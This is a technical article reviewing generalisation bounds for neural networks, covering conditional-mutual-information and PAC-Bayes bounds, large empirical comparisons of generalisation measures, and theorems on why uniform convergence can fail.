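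Later bounds therefore leave out most of the information in the weights. They measure how much can be inferred about the coin tosses from the network's predictions on the 2n examples, from its losses on them, or from the difference between the two losses in each pair. Each of these is a function of the one before, so it can't contain more information about the tosses, and the bounds get tighter. In 2021, Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues used predictions to get non-vacuous bounds for a convolutional network on MNIST and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

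Much of the recent work is theoretical. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) deals with convex problems in which the CMI of every accurate learner grows with n. It measures the information in a randomly projected and rounded version of the output rather than in the output itself. Lu and colleagues unify many of the existing bounds by drawing n + m examples and leaving m of them out of the training sample. With m = 1, the information is much easier to calculate, because there are n + 1 possible training samples instead of 2^n, but the bound can be looser. They illustrate their improvements on simple problems, such as estimating the probability that a coin lands heads.

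The tightest loss-based bound is exact in some cases, but estimating it requires labelled examples from outside the training sample, which already give the test error directly. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, for example, had zero training error and a 14.3% test error on the true labels. Its mistakes reveal a pair's coin toss only when it misclassifies one member, which must be the one it was not trained on. This happens in 14.3% of pairs, so the mistakes contain 0.143 bits of information per pair, which the exact formula converts into a gap of 14.3 points.

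## Whether the alternatives track real generalisation

A bound on a network's error can be close to the true error without moving in the right direction when the data, the network or the training changes, and vice versa. The bounds for the LLaMA2 models are well below the loss of random guessing, but they rise with model size while the training loss falls. Li and Xu's Riemannian Dimension falls along with the measured gap as ResNets get deeper, but its guarantees are vacuous. In experiments on thousands of networks, common measures often moved in the wrong direction, and theorists have proved that some kinds of bound cannot always be close to the true error.

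### Seven criteria

According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, a theory's predicted error should change as the true error does when the difficulty of the data, the number of training examples, the architecture or the training method changes. The prediction should also be close to the true error, quick to compute, and backed by a theorem whose assumptions hold. How much each criterion matters depends on the use. For example, an engineer choosing between architectures can do without a proof.

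The VC bound has a rigorous proof, and there are simple formulas for upper limits on the dimension, but it fails the other five criteria. The least obvious failure concerns the number of training examples, n, because the bound does fall as n grows. But it falls at the same rate for every dataset (like 1/n if the training error is zero), whereas measured errors often fall more slowly, at a rate that depends on the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite Olivier Bousquet and colleagues' explanation that the worst-case data distribution can differ for each n.

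Suppose, for example, that a learner makes mistakes only on one rare input, which has probability p, and only if that input is missing from the n training examples. Its average error is p(1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n for any fixed p. But the worst p for a given n is about 1/n, which gives an error of about 1/(2.7n). The worst-case error therefore falls like 1/n, although no single source has a learning curve of that shape.

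Valle-Pérez and Louis propose a PAC-Bayes bound that does better on most of their criteria. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights gives every training example its correct label. Restricting the prior to such networks gives a posterior with zero training error and a KL divergence of ln(1/P). Leaving out a small confidence term, the kl form of the theorem gives

true error ≤ 1 − P^(1/n)

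With two possible labels, the probabilities of all 2^n labellings of the sample add up to 1, so for random labels P is very unlikely to be much above 2^(−n). The bound is then about 50% or more, as it should be. If the true labels have P = 2^(−n/10), the bound is 7%.

In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, this bound was non-vacuous and followed differences in data, sample size and architecture. It cannot reflect the training method because the formula does not include it. P is far too small to measure by drawing random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate it with a Gaussian process, which describes the limit of infinitely wide networks. The calculated values are therefore not strict guarantees for a finite network.

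### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of these measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and calculated about 40 measures, some taken from theorems and others from experimental work. The main set contained 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three options for seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss would have predicted which networks generalised better.

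Most of the bounds were vacuous, so Jiang and colleagues compared rankings instead of values. For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger generalisation gap. They summarised these comparisons with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed one.

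A measure can get a good τ by reflecting a single influential setting. One that depended only on a network's depth would have scored 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

| Measure | τ, all pairs | τ, one setting at a time | τ, depth only |
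|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| VC bound | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
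| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The VC bound and the number of weights predicted the generalisation gap poorly because deeper and wider networks tended to have smaller gaps. For all seven settings, the spectral-norm bound tended to move in the opposite direction to the gap. More dropout, for example, usually reduced the gap but increased the norms.

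The most successful measures were related to flatness. They depend on how far one can move the weights, either in a random direction (PAC-Bayes) or in the worst one (sharpness), before the training error reaches about 10%. The best measure scales each weight's movement to that weight's size. It is only one part of a bound, so it guarantees nothing about generalisation by itself, and the full bound ranked the networks no better than the original sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds did.

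### What the averages hid

Both scores are averages, so a measure can score well even if it is always wrong under one condition in ten. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory should be judged by its worst performance across the conditions it is meant to explain. They took pairs of conditions that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, and trained ten networks under each condition, so each pair of conditions gave 100 pairs of networks to rank. They ignored differences in the generalisation gap that were too small to distinguish from chance.

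The experiments covered 24 measures, two datasets and more than 1.6 million rankings. For every measure there was at least one pair of conditions for which it ranked all the networks wrongly. This is a severe test, because one bad case among many is enough to fail it, and the results for individual settings are more informative:

- **Training set size.** Most measures fell correctly with more data. Some bounds that use Frobenius norms rose, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.
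- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most cases. One PAC-Bayes flatness measure did well when the number of layers went from three to four and failed completely when it went from four to five.
- **Width.** Every measure failed somewhere. Width usually made so little difference to the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons rose above the noise.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

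On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth on generalisation well, whereas in the later study no measure did much better than chance, even on average. Dropout may account for the difference, since most of the networks in the earlier study used it and those in the later study did not.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, to explain why a measure can work under some conditions and fail under others. Training finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the classes are far apart, this vector is short, and its length gives a good bound on the error. But doubling the vector after training doubles the bound without changing any predicted labels. The short length is a by-product of applying this training method to easy data, not the cause of the low error, so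 a bound that uses it may stop working when the training method changes.

### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked for such failures by changing training in ways that hardly affect the test error. They trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and calculated the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The path norm had been one of the better measures in the study by Jiang and colleagues. With stochastic gradient descent, it started at around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and fluctuated irregularly. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten brought it back to between 100,000 and a million, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

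Part of the problem is that the weights can change in size without changing the function. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel out the scale of the weights before them. For such networks, Zhang and Louis proved that training with a fixed learning rate gives the same function at every step as a matched run in which the learning rate rises exponentially and the weights can grow arbitrarily large. A measure that depends on weight size can therefore grow without limit while the test error stays the same.

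A common PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different. Stability under changes of optimiser is therefore not enough to show that a measure tracks generalisation. The number of weights does not depend on the optimiser at all, yet it ranks networks worse than chance.

Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022, which were among the tightest for image classifiers. Most of the bound's value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose with the number of examples. The KL term hardly changed with the amount of data or the dataset, possibly because each experiment fixed the number of adjustable parameters in the compressed network. The result still shows that a bound can be close to the test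 error mainly because compression has made the network worse at fitting its training data.

The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis, which ignores the optimiser, followed the difficulty of the data in these tests. Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the optimiser when the choice of optimiser changes the function the network learns, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when the test error does not.

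### Bounds that grow with more data

Norm-based bounds can rise as training data increases, when they should fall, even though their formulas have √n in the denominator, where n is the number of training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter showed this in 2019 in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST images, using a batch size of 1. They stopped training when 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10, so all the networks fitted their data about equally well.

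| Quantity | Growth with n |
|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) |
| Distance from the initial weights | at least n^0.4 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n |
| Norm-based bounds on the gap | at least n^0.68 |

Over this range, the test error fell by a factor of about 11 while the bounds rose by a factor of more than 40. The product of spectral norms alone grew by more than the √n in the denominator. A VC bound would have fallen over the same range, though it would still have been vacuous.

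Raising the margin threshold γ, which also appears in the denominator, does not solve the problem. A Locus Lab blog post about the same work sets γ to the median margin of the training examples. Half the examples then fall below the threshold, which already makes the guarantee useless, and the remaining term still grew with n over most of the range. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures fall with more data under the conditions they tested. The growth therefore does not occur in every setting, but it does occur in ordinary networks with ordinary training.

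### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

The norms may describe the trained networks badly, but a better description that picks out a smaller class would not guarantee a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear example in which no description gives a good bound, even if the class contains only classifiers that training finds.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise is about 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step, which sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum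 of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The scores are then as follows:

- **A new example.** The signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y. The new noise is almost at right angles to the noise weights and contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong about once in 25,000 cases.
- **A training example.** The signal again contributes 4y. The example's own noise vector is part of the noise weights, so it contributes about 32y. The score is about 36y, which is correct.
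- **A training example with its noise reversed.** The signal contributes 4y and the noise about −32y. The score is about −28y, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore has a true error close to zero, but it misclassifies every example in the flipped sample, a copy of its training sample with all the noise reversed. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the flipped sample is exactly as likely to occur as the original.

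A uniform-convergence theorem may fail on a fraction δ of all possible samples, but the exceptions must be the same for every classifier. If δ is 25%, then for at least half of all samples, the theorem must hold on both the sample and its flipped version. The classifier trained on such a sample belongs to the class, so the theorem must also cover its error on the flipped version. That error is 100%, while the classifier's true error is almost zero, so any valid bound on the difference must be close to 100 percentage points.

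For comparison, the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers with a margin is about 190 percentage points here regardless of n, because the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to √n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two spheres an input lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples, n, rose from 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new sample, which again has the same distribution as the original. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere, but usually ran between the spheres elsewhere. They conjecture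 that large networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which is why they generalise, but that these boundaries also have many tiny irregularities, which prevent uniform convergence from explaining the generalisation.

### Two ways round the result

This result does not cover one-sided uniform convergence bounds, which only rule out a true error well above the training error. A generalisation guarantee for deep learning needs no more than that. On the flipped sample, the observed error is high and the true error is low, which is the opposite of overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limit, but reply that existing proofs bound the difference between training and true error in both directions. They also show that even standard PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

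One way around the problem is to consider only functions that fit the sample perfectly. The classifier trained on the original sample does not fit the flipped one, so it is excluded there. VC theory already uses this restriction when some hypothesis in the class has zero error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro showed in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) that this approach can succeed where ordinary uniform convergence provably fails.

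They studied linear regression in which the labels depend on a few signal features plus random noise of variance σ². The data also include a huge number of tiny junk features. The shortest weight vector that fits the training data fits the noise in the labels through these junk features. A new example's junk features are almost unrelated to those of the training examples, so the fitted noise adds little error to its prediction, and the true squared error approaches σ², the lowest possible value.

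Ordinary uniform convergence cannot prove this. Over all weight vectors no longer than the learned one, the largest difference between training error and true error grows without limit. Restricting the class to typical results of training still leaves a difference of at least 3σ², while the proof requires a difference of σ². The reason is again a flipped sample. If there are only junk features, weights that fit the sample with the signs of those features reversed predict −y instead of y on the original sample. Their average squared error on the original is 4σ², while their true error is about σ².

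Zhou and colleagues then restricted the class to weight vectors that are short and also fit every training label. For this class they proved an upper bound on the true error that is tight enough to give the correct value, σ². Neither condition is enough alone. The theorem shows that uniform convergence can explain how a model fits noise and still predicts well, but it covers only this linear model with Gaussian data, so it doesn't show that the explanation holds for deep networks.

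Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead apply uniform convergence to a surrogate that stays close to the learned predictor. The gap of the learned predictor is the sum of three differences:

- its true error minus the surrogate's true error,
- the surrogate's true error minus the surrogate's training error,
- the surrogate's training error minus its own training error.

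Only the surrogate's own gap needs uniform convergence. For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels with the noise removed. Its gap shrinks to zero under conditions Peter Bartlett and colleagues had already identified. Its training error on the noisy labels is about σ², and the difference between its true error and the original predictor's also shrinks to zero. Adding these up gives the correct true error of σ². Negrea and colleagues first claimed slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error in the proof, and the corrected theorem uses Bartlett and colleagues' conditions.

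Nobody can calculate this surrogate from real data, because that would require knowing the labels without their noise. It is a tool for proofs and, unlike the surrogates of Bazinet and colleagues, does not certify a particular model. Other methods are also needed to explain part of the generalisation. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a simple classifier with a good bound, but they object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues partly agree, describing their method as dividing generalisation into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that it does not.

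### A limit on bounds for overparameterised models

Most of the bounds discussed so far are functions of the class, the training sample and the trained model. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that when the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension, no such function can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data source.

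The proof compares two situations in which coin tosses determine the labels of d shattered points and the learner sees n examples drawn from these points.

- **A lucky learner.** The algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and outputs it. Its true error is zero.
- **An ordinary learner.** The algorithm picks at random one of the labellings that fit the sample. As for any learner on randomly labelled shattered points, its average error is at least 25% if n is at most half of d.

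In both situations, the output is a random labelling that agrees with the sample. Someone who sees only the sample and the output cannot tell the two situations apart, so any estimate of the true error must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. A valid bound must hold for the ordinary learner, so it is loose for the lucky one. Gastpar and colleagues show that this failure affects about half of all combinations of algorithm and source in this construction.

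In their view, the theorem covers VC and Rademacher bounds, norm and margin bounds, sharpness measures, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior and some compression bounds. They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree. The description-length bounds for language models are PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, but the theorem's condition on n may not hold for these models. With 16-bit weights, the VC dimension is at most 16 times the number of weights, so a model trained on 20 tokens per weight has more examples than its VC dimension if every token counts as an example.

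The theorem still allows a bound to be close to the true error in the cases that matter in practice. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% for their MNIST network remains valid, but Gastpar and colleagues say its tightness depends on unstated assumptions, for example that gradient descent on such images finds a flat minimum near the starting point. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the algorithms and data sources for which it is meant to be tight.

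A bound that also uses a full description of the learning algorithm, as stability bounds can, would distinguish the lucky learner from the ordinary one. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that learning well can still conflict with knowing that one has learned well. In one example, each function multiplies the input's coordinates by fixed coefficients, adds the results and outputs the remainder after division by 11. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on 10 out of 11 inputs, so a learner that outputs one of them is either exactly right or wrong on about 91% of inputs.

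With fewer examples than coefficients, several functions fit the sample, and the learner must prefer some over others. It succeeds if the true function is one it prefers and fails otherwise, but the sample often looks the same in both cases. For learners with such a preference, no method can estimate the true error to within 45 percentage points in more than about 60% of cases, and tossing a coin would achieve 50%.

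Neither theorem applies to held-out tests, because they use extra data. Bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the source, such as mutual-information bounds, can also be tight. But Gastpar and colleagues note that when researchers can calculate such a bound accurately, they learn about as much as they would from a held-out test, and they still can't tell from it which properties of the data and the algorithm made learning succeed.
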